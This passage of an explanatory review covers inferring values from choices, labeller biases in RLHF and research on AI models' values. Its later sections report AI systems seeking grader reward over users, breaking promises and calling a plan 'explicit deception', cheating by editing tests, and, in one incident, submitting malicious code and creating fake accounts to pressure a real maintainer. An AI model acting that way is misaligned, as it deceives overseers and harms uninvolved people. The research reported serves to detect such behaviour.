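Here the state *x* is whether the bicycle is sound. Suppose she gains *g* by buying a sound bicycle, loses *l* by buying a faulty one, and gets nothing by walking away. The cheap bicycles she buys are sound 73% of the time, so 0.73 × g must be at least 0.27 × l. Those she rejects are sound 27% of the time, so 0.27 × g can be at most 0.73 × l. Her loss from a faulty cheap bicycle is therefore between 0.37 and 2.7 times her gain from a sound one. For expensive bicycles, the range is 0.14 to 7.4. It is wider because she judges expensive bicycles more accurately, and when she is nearly sure before she acts, the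 same action is best for a wide range of gains and losses.

The second set, "no improving attention cycles", compares her ways of inspecting across settings. If she could gain by inspecting cheap bicycles as she inspects expensive ones, and the reverse, she wasn't stopping optimally. To keep the algebra short, assume that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Let *s₁* and *s₂* be what a mistake costs her with cheap and expensive bicycles, and let *z₁* and *z₂* be the average costs of inspecting them. Then

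0.73 × s₁ − z₁ ≥ 0.88 × s₁ − z₂

0.88 × s₂ − z₂ ≥ 0.73 × s₂ − z₁

and together these give

0.15 × s₁ ≤ z₂ − z₁ ≤ 0.15 × s₂

The observer can infer that mistakes matter at least as much to her with expensive bicycles as with cheap ones, and that the cost of the extra care lies between the two limits. If that cost is 3, stakes of 10 and 40 fit, and so do stakes of 15 and 25. The fit also survives doubling all the numbers. The method therefore yields a set of possible utilities and costs. Data on more bicycles of the same kinds can't shrink the set, since the observer already knows the frequencies exactly.

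Two kinds of further information can narrow the range of what a mistake might cost her. The first is how long she takes. If her inspections follow the drift-diffusion model with a drift of 0.5, her accuracies with cheap and expensive bicycles correspond to average times of 0.92 and 3.05 units. If each unit of time costs her 1, the extra care costs 2.1. Since she takes that care only with expensive bicycles, a mistake costs her at most about 14 with cheap ones and at least about 14 with expensive ones. The second is her behavior in a third setting. If she is right 82% of the time with mid-priced bicycles, after 1.9 units on average, a mistake there must cost her between about 11 and 18. The upper limit for cheap bicycles also falls to 11, and the lower limit for expensive ones rises to 18.

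The underlying theorem comes from economics, where Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean proved it in 2015 for rational inattention. In that model, a person chooses how accurately to inform herself, at a cost that depends on the accuracy, and then takes the action that looks best. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, explains why the theorem also covers stopping problems. The dealer's stopping rule determines how many checks she makes but not what each check would reveal, so we can treat the whole series of checks as one observation whose cost is their total cost. Choosing when to stop is then a way of choosing how well informed to be. The theorem doesn't assume a particular formula for the cost of information, so it applies whether people's thresholds fall over time or stay fixed.

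The test is very easy to pass when the observer knows neither the stakes nor the cost of inspecting, because setting all of them to zero satisfies every inequality, whatever the dealer does. Krishnamurthy suggests excluding such trivial solutions by requiring the inequalities to hold with some margin, and notes that the test has little power when utilities and costs are both unknown. It is more powerful when the observer knows one of them. If the observer knows from prices that mistakes cost the dealer more with expensive bicycles, but the dealer is more accurate with cheap ones, no cost of inspecting can make her behaviour optimal.

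Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy write that data that pass the test "must be generated by an optimal stopping agent". This is true only in their special sense of optimal, which compares the strategies the agent used in the observed settings with each other, not with every possible strategy. An agent who stops out of habit could also pass, so the test can refute optimal stopping but can't establish it.

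The observer also has to know the true state, which limits what the method can reveal about tastes. The observer can easily find out later whether a bicycle was sound, but when someone chooses between two snacks, the uncertain state is how much she would enjoy each one, which is what the observer wants to learn. The method is therefore best suited to choices that depend on a checkable fact, where the unknown is how much the chooser minds each kind of mistake. Krishnamurthy reports that the commenting behaviour of groups of YouTube users is consistent with rational inattention, and that the fitted models predicted it very accurately. This is evidence from real people, but good predictions don't show that the utilities are right.

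### Measuring the process while holding values fixed

Much of the newest work estimates how people decide but assumes that what they want is already known. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models agents that act sensibly on faulty memories. Someone looking for a lost phone may search several unlikely rooms because she misremembers where she last used it. An observer who assumes that her memory is perfect may conclude that she wanted something in those rooms.

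Their algorithm keeps a list of candidate memory strengths and, for each one, many guesses about what the agent currently remembers. After every move, it gives more weight to the candidates that made the move likely. In a simulated maze where the agent had to remember an object to know which way to turn, the algorithm needed fewer than 100 steps to infer how fast the agent's memory faded. An assistant could use this to decide whether a reminder is enough or the person needs to be told where to go. But the observer already knew the agent's goal, the maze and the general form of forgetting.

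In *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026) look for the environments that would reveal the most about a person's thinking before they collect any data. They score each environment by its expected information gain, which is the observer's initial uncertainty about the parameters minus the average uncertainty expected after observing the person's behavior.

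Their simulated participants paid to uncover payoffs in a branching tree, then chose a path through it. Each participant planned one, two or three steps ahead and remembered the last two or five payoffs, giving six combinations. In a tree with two levels, all six kinds of participant behaved alike, so an exact Bayesian observer identified the right combination only 17% of the time, no better than guessing. With five levels, it was right 88% of the time. Much of the paper is about a neural network that ranks the trees more quickly, although ranking them by depth gave the same order in the main comparison. The observer knew the payoffs throughout. To learn values as well, it would need situations that distinguish the effects of values from those of the decision process, as swapping the default does in the canteen.

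Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Cognition as Decisions Unfold in Words*, analysed recordings of 400 older adults describing how they would walk through a supermarket to collect the ingredients for a dish, a task that clinicians use to screen for cognitive decline. They used a language model to turn each transcript into a series of moves on a map, then estimated each person's β based on the value of each move for the task. Four other parameters described effort: how long the person spoke, how much they said, how many exchanges they needed and how long they paused.

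To check the estimates, Kang and colleagues simulated shoppers with known parameters on the same map, and each estimate responded almost only to the parameter it was meant to measure. The real participants had no known true parameters to compare with, but adding their estimates to clinical scores improved the detection of cognitive impairment. The task fixed what counted as a good move, so someone who doubles back because she likes looking at the shelves would get the same low score as someone who has lost track of her list. This simplification is reasonable in a medical test but would be a serious flaw in a study of what people want.

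Researchers usually have to set up and run a new estimation for every model they want to try. To address this, Huang, Schumacher and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling*, trained a single neural network to infer model parameters, using 192 million datasets simulated from randomly chosen versions of three sequential sampling models. After a day of training, the network could estimate the parameters of any of more than 14.6 billion versions almost instantly. Its errors were only slightly larger than those of networks trained for one version each.

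The network also reproduced most of the pattern in real people's choices and decision times when they judged whether statements were true, named colours or judged orientations. These tasks have right answers, so the drift measured how well people did the task rather than what they preferred. When the researchers extended the network to the attentional drift-diffusion model, it couldn't reliably recover the weight of the unattended option from simulated data, and neither could a network built for that purpose. An observer needs that weight to correct someone's choices for where they looked. Huang and colleagues also warn of a "theory gap", since accurate estimates of a model's parameters don't show that the model is adequate. Fast estimation still makes it practical to fit many rival processes to the same choices and see whether the inferred values change.

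None of these studies inferred real people's values and compared them with values known from another source. The simulations come closest, but their agents followed the same model that the observer assumed. A better test would be to pay people for outcomes on a scale that the observer can't see, then check whether a method that infers the process recovers the scale more accurately than the Boltzmann model does. Krueger and colleagues' participants already chose among payoffs that the researchers had set, so such an experiment would need little new equipment. It would cover only goals that people adopt for money, and people may pursue their own goals differently.

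## What this means for training AI on human judgements

A reward model doesn't represent how labellers (the people who compare a chatbot's answers) decide which answer is better, so it can score one of their shortcuts as if it were one of their values. Training then teaches the chatbot to give answers that the shortcut favours.

### From a hurried choice to a chatbot's habit

Suppose labellers are comparing two answers to the question of when the Suez Canal opened. The first gives the right year, 1869, in a few words. The second is a confident paragraph that gives 1859, the year digging began. Four labellers in ten look up the date and choose the short answer. The other six are in a hurry and choose the paragraph because it looks more thorough.

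The Bradley-Terry model fits this split by scoring the paragraph 0.41 higher, which is the natural logarithm of 6/4. If many comparisons split this way, the reward model will also give high scores to long, confident answers to other questions.

The developers then train the chatbot to earn high scores without moving too far from its original behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal result of this training:

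new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(k × score)

Here *k* sets how hard the training pushes for high scores. If the chatbot originally gave the two answers equally often, after training it gives the wrong year 60% of the time when *k* is 1, 88% when *k* is 5 and 98% when *k* is 10. With a large *k*, a shortcut that swayed only a small majority of labellers affects the chatbot's answer almost every time. The effect is much smaller if the chatbot was already fairly sure of the right answer. If it originally gave the wrong year only 1% of the time, a *k* of 5 would raise that to about 7%.

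### How labellers read

Labellers work quickly. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 people typically spent 47 or 48 seconds on each judgement, then at least three and a half minutes explaining it aloud.

de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, recorded what 300 labellers read by blurring all the text except where the mouse pointed. The labellers rarely skipped the beginning of an answer but often skipped the end, especially if they went on to reject it. They could easily have missed a mistake or a caveat in the last paragraph.

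Labellers who agreed with each other had read no more of the text than those who disagreed. De Langis and colleagues take this as a sign that skimming doesn't necessarily harm quality, but it is weak evidence, because two labellers who both skip the ending can agree and both be wrong. Labellers also reread the answer they chose more often than the one they rejected, perhaps to confirm a decision they had already made.

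### What labellers favour

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) searched seven collections of human feedback for features that make an answer more likely to win. They left out questions with one correct answer, such as mathematics problems. They used a neural network to find recurring differences between paired answers and a language model to describe each difference in words. They then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, holding length constant. The table gives some of their results in percentage points.

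| Collection | Feature of the answer | Change in chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena, a public site for comparing chatbots | Headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF, Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harm | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 |
| PRISM, conversations often about values | Asserts definite opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |

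People evidently don't prefer confident answers on every topic. Someone may want a definite answer about which laptop to buy and a neutral one about abortion, in which case there is no single "confidence bias" to subtract from every judgement. Length may also affect judgements less than is commonly thought. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that labellers in HH-RLHF consistently but only modestly favoured longer answers.

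These are correlations, so an answer with a given feature may be preferred because of something else that tends to accompany that feature. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, therefore had a language model rewrite answers so that the two versions differed mainly in one feature. They tested length, list formatting, jargon, excessive agreement with the user, and vagueness, and collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, people slightly disliked the features (a correlation of −0.12 with their choices), while the reward model favoured them (+0.36).

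The likely source is fairly weak patterns in the reward models' training data. When only one of two answers used a list, labellers chose that answer 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. So a reward model can exaggerate a shortcut before the chatbot's training begins.

The rewritten pairs also help to separate what labellers want from what misleads them. The link between lists and people's choices was stronger in the rewritten pairs than in the training data, which suggests that people like lists for their own sake, probably because lists are easy to read. The link between jargon and choices was weaker in the rewritten pairs. The original labellers may have taken jargon as a sign of expertise. If so, an observer who concludes that they valued jargon itself would be wrong about what they wanted. Different people judged the two sets, so the comparison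 is imperfect.

Agreement with the user is harder to interpret. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on 30 to 40% of the questions.

A labeller who shares the user's misconception will mistakenly prefer a reply that agrees with it, and would presumably change her mind if she knew the facts. Another labeller may know the facts and still prefer the agreeing reply because it is kinder. Kindness may be a real value for her, though probably not one she wants a chatbot to put first when it gives medical advice. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the preference for agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the question also judges the replies. Giving the same replies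 to independent labellers would test this and show how much of the preference comes from people judging replies to their own questions.

### Whether the errors average out

Defenders of the usual method can accept all of this and still argue that it works, and they seem to be right when one answer is clearly better. If labellers pick the better answer more often than not in every kind of comparison, enough data will give the right ranking despite individual mistakes. Developers also want a useful chatbot rather than a theory of how labellers think, so a reward model that predicts judgements well may be all they need.

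Collecting more labels averages out errors only if the errors are unrelated. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, point out that it won't remove the effects of mood or tiredness if working conditions push most labellers the same way. They offer this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and have no evidence yet that labellers' stress has changed how any real chatbot behaves.

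There is better evidence that labellers are inconsistent. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found a labeller who rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Such errors may not average out. In a set of harm ratings, the less consistent half of the labellers rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale than the more consistent half did. Leaving out highly inconsistent labellers reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

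This shows that the choice of labellers matters, but not that the consistent ones are right. Part of the link may be mechanical, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

The second half of the defence, that good prediction is enough, has a different weakness. A reward model may predict choices well among the answers labellers saw, but training pushes the chatbot towards higher-scoring answers for which nobody has checked the predictions. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) also note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that two reward models can rank every pair of answers identically and still produce different chatbots, because training responds to the size of the scores. In the Suez example, doubling the gap between the scores has the same effect as doubling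 *k*. Anything that distorts the apparent strength of labellers' preferences, such as haste or reliance on a simple rule, can therefore change what the chatbot does.

### What corrections achieve

Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on extra pairs in which the rejected answer had an exaggerated form of one feature. On average, the models then disagreed with the human majority in 32.5% of cases, down from 39.4%. Most of the improvement was for vagueness and jargon. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for excessive agreement. The original models had favoured these two features no more than people did, so the retraining worked against something that people wanted or at least didn't mind.

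Correcting one feature can also make another worse. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model with a penalty for long answers. Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. The same training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy. One plausible reason is that caveats add words, so a model penalized for length drops them.

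Testing the reward model alone would not have revealed this. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the problem elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true value of every answer. Developers have to train the chatbot, or at least select its highest-scoring answers, and then measure several features at once. None of the 30 published correction methods the researchers surveyed came with enough evidence of this kind to show that it worked.

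Shapira and colleagues derive how large a penalty for agreeing with false beliefs must be to stop training from making a chatbot more agreeable than it was originally. When there are only two possible replies, the penalty equals the gap between their scores. They haven't tested the penalty in training, and it requires a reliable way to detect agreement, which people often express only by leaving things out.

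Movva and colleagues changed the labels instead. LMArena users tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic answers. Relabelling the harmful examples improved a reward model's score on a safety test by 37% without reducing its overall performance. Yet many of those users may have wanted the answer they voted for. Developers can justify overruling them by pointing to the harm to other people, but they are then making a moral decision about whose interests count, rather than correcting a mistake about what the users value.

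### Language models as judges of people

Developers also use language models in place of human labellers, which removes human haste but introduces the model's own assumptions about people. In tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, three commercial models chose the excessively agreeable answer about 75 to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

*Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. In the first task, the models predicted people's choices in 9,831 problems, each offering two gambles. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the rule of always taking the gamble that pays more on average. People's choices correlated at only 0.48 with that rule and at about 0.61 with GPT-4o's predictions. Part of the gap between 0.94 and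 0.48 arises because the rule gives all-or-nothing answers while groups of people split, but the models clearly overestimated how much people calculate.

In the second task, the models saw 47 choices between bundles of sweets or of electric shocks, and judged how strongly each choice suggested that the chooser preferred one particular item. GPT-4o's ranking of the choices correlated with people's ranking at 0.97 for sweets and 0.87 for shocks. People, too, tend to interpret others as more rational than they are.

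A language model can therefore match human interpretations almost perfectly and still be wrong about the person whose choices it interprets. It may well infer that the shopper who bought the flashy packet of peanuts likes the packaging, as many people would. Those people would approve of the inference, so their approval wouldn't reveal the error.

There is little evidence on newer models. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) gave GPT-4o and o1-mini the age, gender, education and income of people who had taken part in lottery experiments. Both models predicted more cautious choices than people had made, so models don't always err by predicting that people are too rational. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) and *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) report that reasoning models, or newer models generally, make risky choices that are close to maximising the average payoff.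 These results are about the models' own choices, and their predictions of people's choices may differ. Training could help improve those predictions. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) trained a model to predict people's choices in the same kind of gambles, and its reasoning came to include effects such as giving too much weight to small probabilities.

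### Clicks and viewing time

Platforms that recommend videos or music learn from clicks and viewing time, which record even quicker choices than a labeller's. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue that such data can mislead a platform because people sometimes choose things they don't want. Someone who watches videos until two in the morning may have loved them or may wish she had stopped at eleven. The researchers treat her considered, long-run preferences as her actual ones, the same normative assumption the dual-system method makes about the dieter.

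A user who knows about the problem can try to correct the platform, though this takes some effort. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) describes someone who wants calm music while she works, on a service that keeps playing songs until she stops it. Suppose lively music keeps her listening for ten songs and calm music for four, and that she always accepts calm music when the service offers it. A service that maximises listening time will keep offering lively music, and treating it as what she wants, unless she turns it down more than six times in ten.

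Some field evidence suggests that what people engage with can differ from what they prefer on reflection. In a 2023 audit of Twitter, Smitha Milli and colleagues compared posts selected by the platform's engagement-based ranking with those in a chronological feed. The ranking showed users more angry and hostile political posts, and users did not prefer the political posts it selected for them. Ranking posts by what users said they wanted reduced the hostility but risked showing people more of what they already agreed with. Asking for considered judgements may therefore remove the influence of impulse but not the bias towards views people already hold, which also affects labellers.

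## Reading values from the behaviour of AI systems

Developers infer an AI system's values mostly to learn what it will do when it has more freedom or when nobody is checking, whereas an adviser infers a person's values in order to serve her.

### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model writes one token at a time. Its neural network computes a score for every possible next token, and the Boltzmann formula turns the scores into probabilities, with β equal to 1 divided by a setting called the temperature. A program draws a token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the network then computes new scores.

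Whoever runs the model chooses its temperature. Halving the temperature changes the model's choices exactly as doubling the evidence threshold changed a person's. The difference is that the observer can know the model's temperature.

However, the scores are for tokens rather than for the options they describe. A model that recommends a road might begin with "Take", "The" or "I'd", and the scores for these depend more on phrasing than on the roads. The formula is therefore exact for tokens but may not hold for options. Asking the model to answer with a single letter makes the token scores correspond more closely to the options, though the score for "A" may also include a tendency to answer "A" whichever option it labels.

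The comparison with evidence accumulation is weak for answers without written reasoning. The network does about the same amount of computation for each token, so a close decision takes no longer than an easy one, and randomness enters only when the answer is sampled. The comparison is stronger when a model reasons in writing first, because the length of the reasoning varies and a second run can end differently. But each sentence affects the later ones, so the sentences are not independent samples of evidence, and the model may not stop at a fixed threshold of evidence. The text may also justify an answer that was already settled. Before treating the length of the reasoning as a decision time, an observer should check that the reasoning gets shorter as known differences in value between the options grow.

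### Utilities from forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. The models had to reply with only "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question in both orders, combined the answers, and fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome *x* varies around an average μ(x) with variance σ²(x):

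P(x chosen over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the language model picks the better outcome 84% of the time.

Larger models made more coherent choices. If a model chose by tossing a coin, a quarter of all triples of outcomes would form a cycle, but in the largest models fewer than 1% did. The fitted utilities also predicted new choices better in larger models, and a larger model's utility for a lottery, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, was closer to the average utility of its possible results.

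These results show that the choices aren't random, but choices made by a simple rule can be just as coherent. The woman who chose flats by take-the-best never contradicted herself. A language model that always picked the more pleasant-sounding description would make choices with no cycles, and its utilities would measure how pleasant each description sounds.

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether superficial changes affected the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, reworded them, introduced typing errors, replaced "A" and "B" with other labels, and put the questions in the middle of programming work. The utilities stayed highly correlated throughout. This is good evidence for the broad ranking but probably weaker evidence for close comparisons, because the list runs from a free kayak to an asteroid strike, and the easy pairs can keep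 the correlation high.

Other researchers have found much less stable answers. In 2023, Peiyi Wang and colleagues used ChatGPT to judge its own answers against those of a weaker chatbot, Vicuna-13B, and could make Vicuna win on 66 of 80 questions by changing which answer came first. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found in 2025 that models' answers about cultural values varied greatly with the format of the question.

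Asking in both orders removes only part of the problem. Suppose a model favours whichever option comes first, by 2 units of log-odds. The table shows the effect on a weak and a strong preference for *x*.

| True preference for x (log-odds) | Picks x when it comes first | Picks x when it comes second | Average | Preference inferred from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92% | 18% | 55% | 0.2 |
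| 3 | 99% | 73% | 86% | 1.8 |

The ranking stays the same, but the strong preference now looks almost nine times as large as the weak one instead of six times. Averaging the log-odds instead of the percentages would recover both preferences exactly. A model that always answered "A" would appear indifferent between all the options.

The instruction to answer only "A" or "B" also prevents a model from declining to rank two outcomes. A third option, such as "no preference", would help to distinguish a firm ranking from a forced one.

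This matters most for the study's best-known result, that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the utility of saving *N* lives in each country as a × ln(N) + b, then calculated how many lives in one country matched one in another. If *a* is the same for both countries, the exchange rate is

exp(difference in b / a)

Suppose the difference in *b* is 0.46 and the noise in each comparison has a standard deviation of 1. With one life on each side, the model chooses to save the Japanese life 68% of the time. If *a* is 1, the exchange rate is 1.6 to one. If *a* is 0.2, because the model hardly responds to the number of lives, the same difference in *b* gives a rate of ten to one. An extreme exchange rate can come from insensitivity to numbers, which people also show when they judge by feeling.

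Judged against the four aims, the utilities are best at predicting more forced choices of the same kind. They are worse at predicting answers to open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, where the largest models named their highest-utility option a little over 60% of the time. The broad ranking seems fairly robust, at least for the models tested. The lottery results give some support to the estimated strengths of preference, but the exchange rates need much more support.

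It is harder to determine what a model would endorse on reflection. Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o may deny valuing one country's people above another's if asked outright. We would normally give weight to such a denial from a person, but a language model's training rewards it for answering such questions acceptably, so its denial is weaker evidence.

### Fitting reward functions and trade-offs

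In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) used a known reward function to train two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language. They then applied inverse reinforcement learning, using the models' internal representations of text to look for reward functions that scored non-toxic text above toxic text. The inferred functions classified sentences as toxic or not with 84% and 89% accuracy. Training fresh copies of the models with these functions reduced toxicity about as much as the original reward had.

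The method did not identify the scores themselves. For the smaller model, eight inferred reward functions classified text about equally well but gave rewards and penalties of very different sizes. The model was trained with one known reward function, so these differences seem to show only what the evidence left open. Joselowitz and colleagues seem wrong to see them as a strength on the grounds that the functions could represent different human preferences. The researchers had also chosen toxicity as the contrast in advance, so the method had little chance of finding an unsuspected goal.

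A more detailed model of the chooser can give parameters a clearer meaning. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models*, used a model of polite speech that psychologists had developed for people. A speaker thinks a friend's cake deserves one star out of five and has to choose among eight remarks, such as "not amazing". The probability of each remark rises exponentially with

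α × (w₁ × informativeness + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × impression)

The third term measures how well the remark conveys the balance of honesty and kindness the speaker wants to project. A separate parameter, φ, describes that balance, from 0 (pure kindness) to 1 (pure information).

Telling language models to be informative or kind moved their parameters in the expected direction, and further than the same instructions moved people's. Models that reasoned before answering had a φ about 0.2 higher than models that didn't, and a larger reasoning budget did not raise it significantly further. If reasoning only raised an evidence threshold, it would make choices more consistent without changing the balance between goals. But some of the reasoning and non-reasoning versions were different models, so the difference in φ may not be due to reasoning alone.

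Murthy and colleagues also followed two open models through training with two sets of feedback and two training methods. The parameters changed most in the first quarter of training, and the choice of starting model mattered more than the feedback. An observer may therefore think a chatbot got its values from its human labellers when it had them before the labellers judged any of its answers.

The fit was only moderate, with an average squared error of 0.03 on new data, compared with 0.06 for parameters drawn at random. The three goals also come from studies of people, and Murthy and colleagues accept that other goals might describe language models better. A language model that wrote "not amazing" only because the phrase often follows descriptions of bad cakes in its training text would still receive weights for honesty and kindness.

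### Changing what a model believes

Experimenters can make two copies of an AI system, give them opposite beliefs and compare what they do, which they can't do with a person. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) uses this method to separate two explanations of good behaviour. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs. The model may behave well because it follows its developers' intentions, or because it is a reward-seeker, which does whatever it believes the grader rewards. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

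The method has four steps:

1. Write documents in which the grader rewards one style of code and users prefer another, plus a second set in which the preferences are the other way round.
2. Train one copy of the model on each set.
3. Give both copies the same programming tasks.
4. Compare how often each copy uses the first style.

Each copy of the model read about 9,200 invented documents, including news articles and company memos, that described what the grader and users wanted. The documents never described how AI models behaved, so the copies couldn't simply imitate an example. The researchers didn't state the preferences in the prompt because a model might disbelieve them or recognise a test. If the copy whose documents said the grader wanted a particular style uses that style much more often, the model follows the grader.

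The documents have to describe the two parties as having conflicting preferences. In early trials, the documents described only one party's preference, and models inferred that the others shared it. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, was told that European law required a certain style and inferred that the leadership must want it too.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified all three correctly. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users seemed to lean slightly towards the grader. The original model already leaned that way, but training had moved it towards users. The method may therefore be better at detecting a change than at showing whom a model favours overall.

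The researchers then tested four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, before any safety training. On average across 14 sets of tasks, the model became more likely during training to side with the grader against users, leadership or European law. Its preferences among the other three changed comparatively little. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

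The same method worked for honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool it needed to finish the task. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
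|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing the belief about the grader multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early stage and by almost 70 at the late stage. An observer who saw only the right-hand column would conclude that training had made the model more honest. A second task, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that another organisation, Redwood Research, had trained on programming tasks where they learned to cheat by editing the tests. This training raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

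This is stronger evidence than any number of ordinary choices could give, because it shows that a belief about the grader changes what the model does. But the o3 results come from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and training on the documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs. The method also took a lot of tuning, so a small effect in a new model might only mean that the documents hadn't changed its beliefs.

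Another possible explanation for the honesty result is that the model followed the grader in an attempt to serve the company's leaders, since a company's grader may be better evidence of its priorities than its leaders' statements are. The contrasting documents make this less likely but don't rule it out. In one transcript, which the researchers picked as an illustration, the late model called its plan "explicit deception" and went ahead with it.

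### When a model's answers and actions disagree

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well Anthropic's Mythos 5 could retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model had internet access, the usual cyber safeguards were off, and the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

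The model had described the people it targeted as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether that belief explained the attack. They restarted the model from just before it submitted the code, this time with simulated tools, and edited its summary of its earlier work. Each edit added that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, or that the model was on the real internet.

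With about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When it was left to continue the task instead of being asked, it attacked in every observed run, even with 16 edits. Adding a section that told it not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 runs. Five of the six other models tested also often attacked in situations where they said an attack would be harmful. When the models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between their answers and their actions was clear in three of the seven.

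An observer who treats the model's answers as its beliefs will infer that it cared more about the task than about the harm. Someone who relies on its written reasoning may instead infer that it saw no harm, because it often argued that the maintainer was simulated. It argued this poorly, for example by treating a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers keep such files.

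Simple oversight is not a good explanation either. The edits were like warning a driver who has forgotten the ice, which should make her change her route. But a warning in the summary may not affect each later step, and across the models, only 11 to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack included any explicit reasoning about real-world harm.

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. If so, it would be a mistake to treat either the answers or the attack as showing the model's real values and the other as a lapse. The model's behaviour in similar tasks is clearly better evidence than its answers for predicting what it will do during a long task.

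### What reruns and internal evidence add

Rerunning a model avoids several problems that make people's values hard to infer. An observer can restart the model from the same point many times, change one fact, and measure the effect without fatigue or memory of earlier answers distorting the result. Comparing versions of the model from different stages of training can also show when a tendency appeared.

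Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. Mazeika and colleagues found that a simple linear calculation on a large model's activity predicted its choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. This shows that the activity contains information that predicts the choices, but not that the model uses that information to choose. A calculation that detected how pleasant a description sounds might predict the choices just as well.

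Interventions can show that a model uses such information. Højmark and colleagues describe Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5, in which suppressing the model's internal representation of a grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. In another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

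A cause of behaviour still isn't necessarily a value. Hurry made the cyclist take the hill road more often, but she didn't value hurrying. The observer therefore still needs a normative assumption. For a person, we can often base that assumption on her view of her mistakes, but a model's view of its mistakes is partly a product of the training that the observer is trying to assess.

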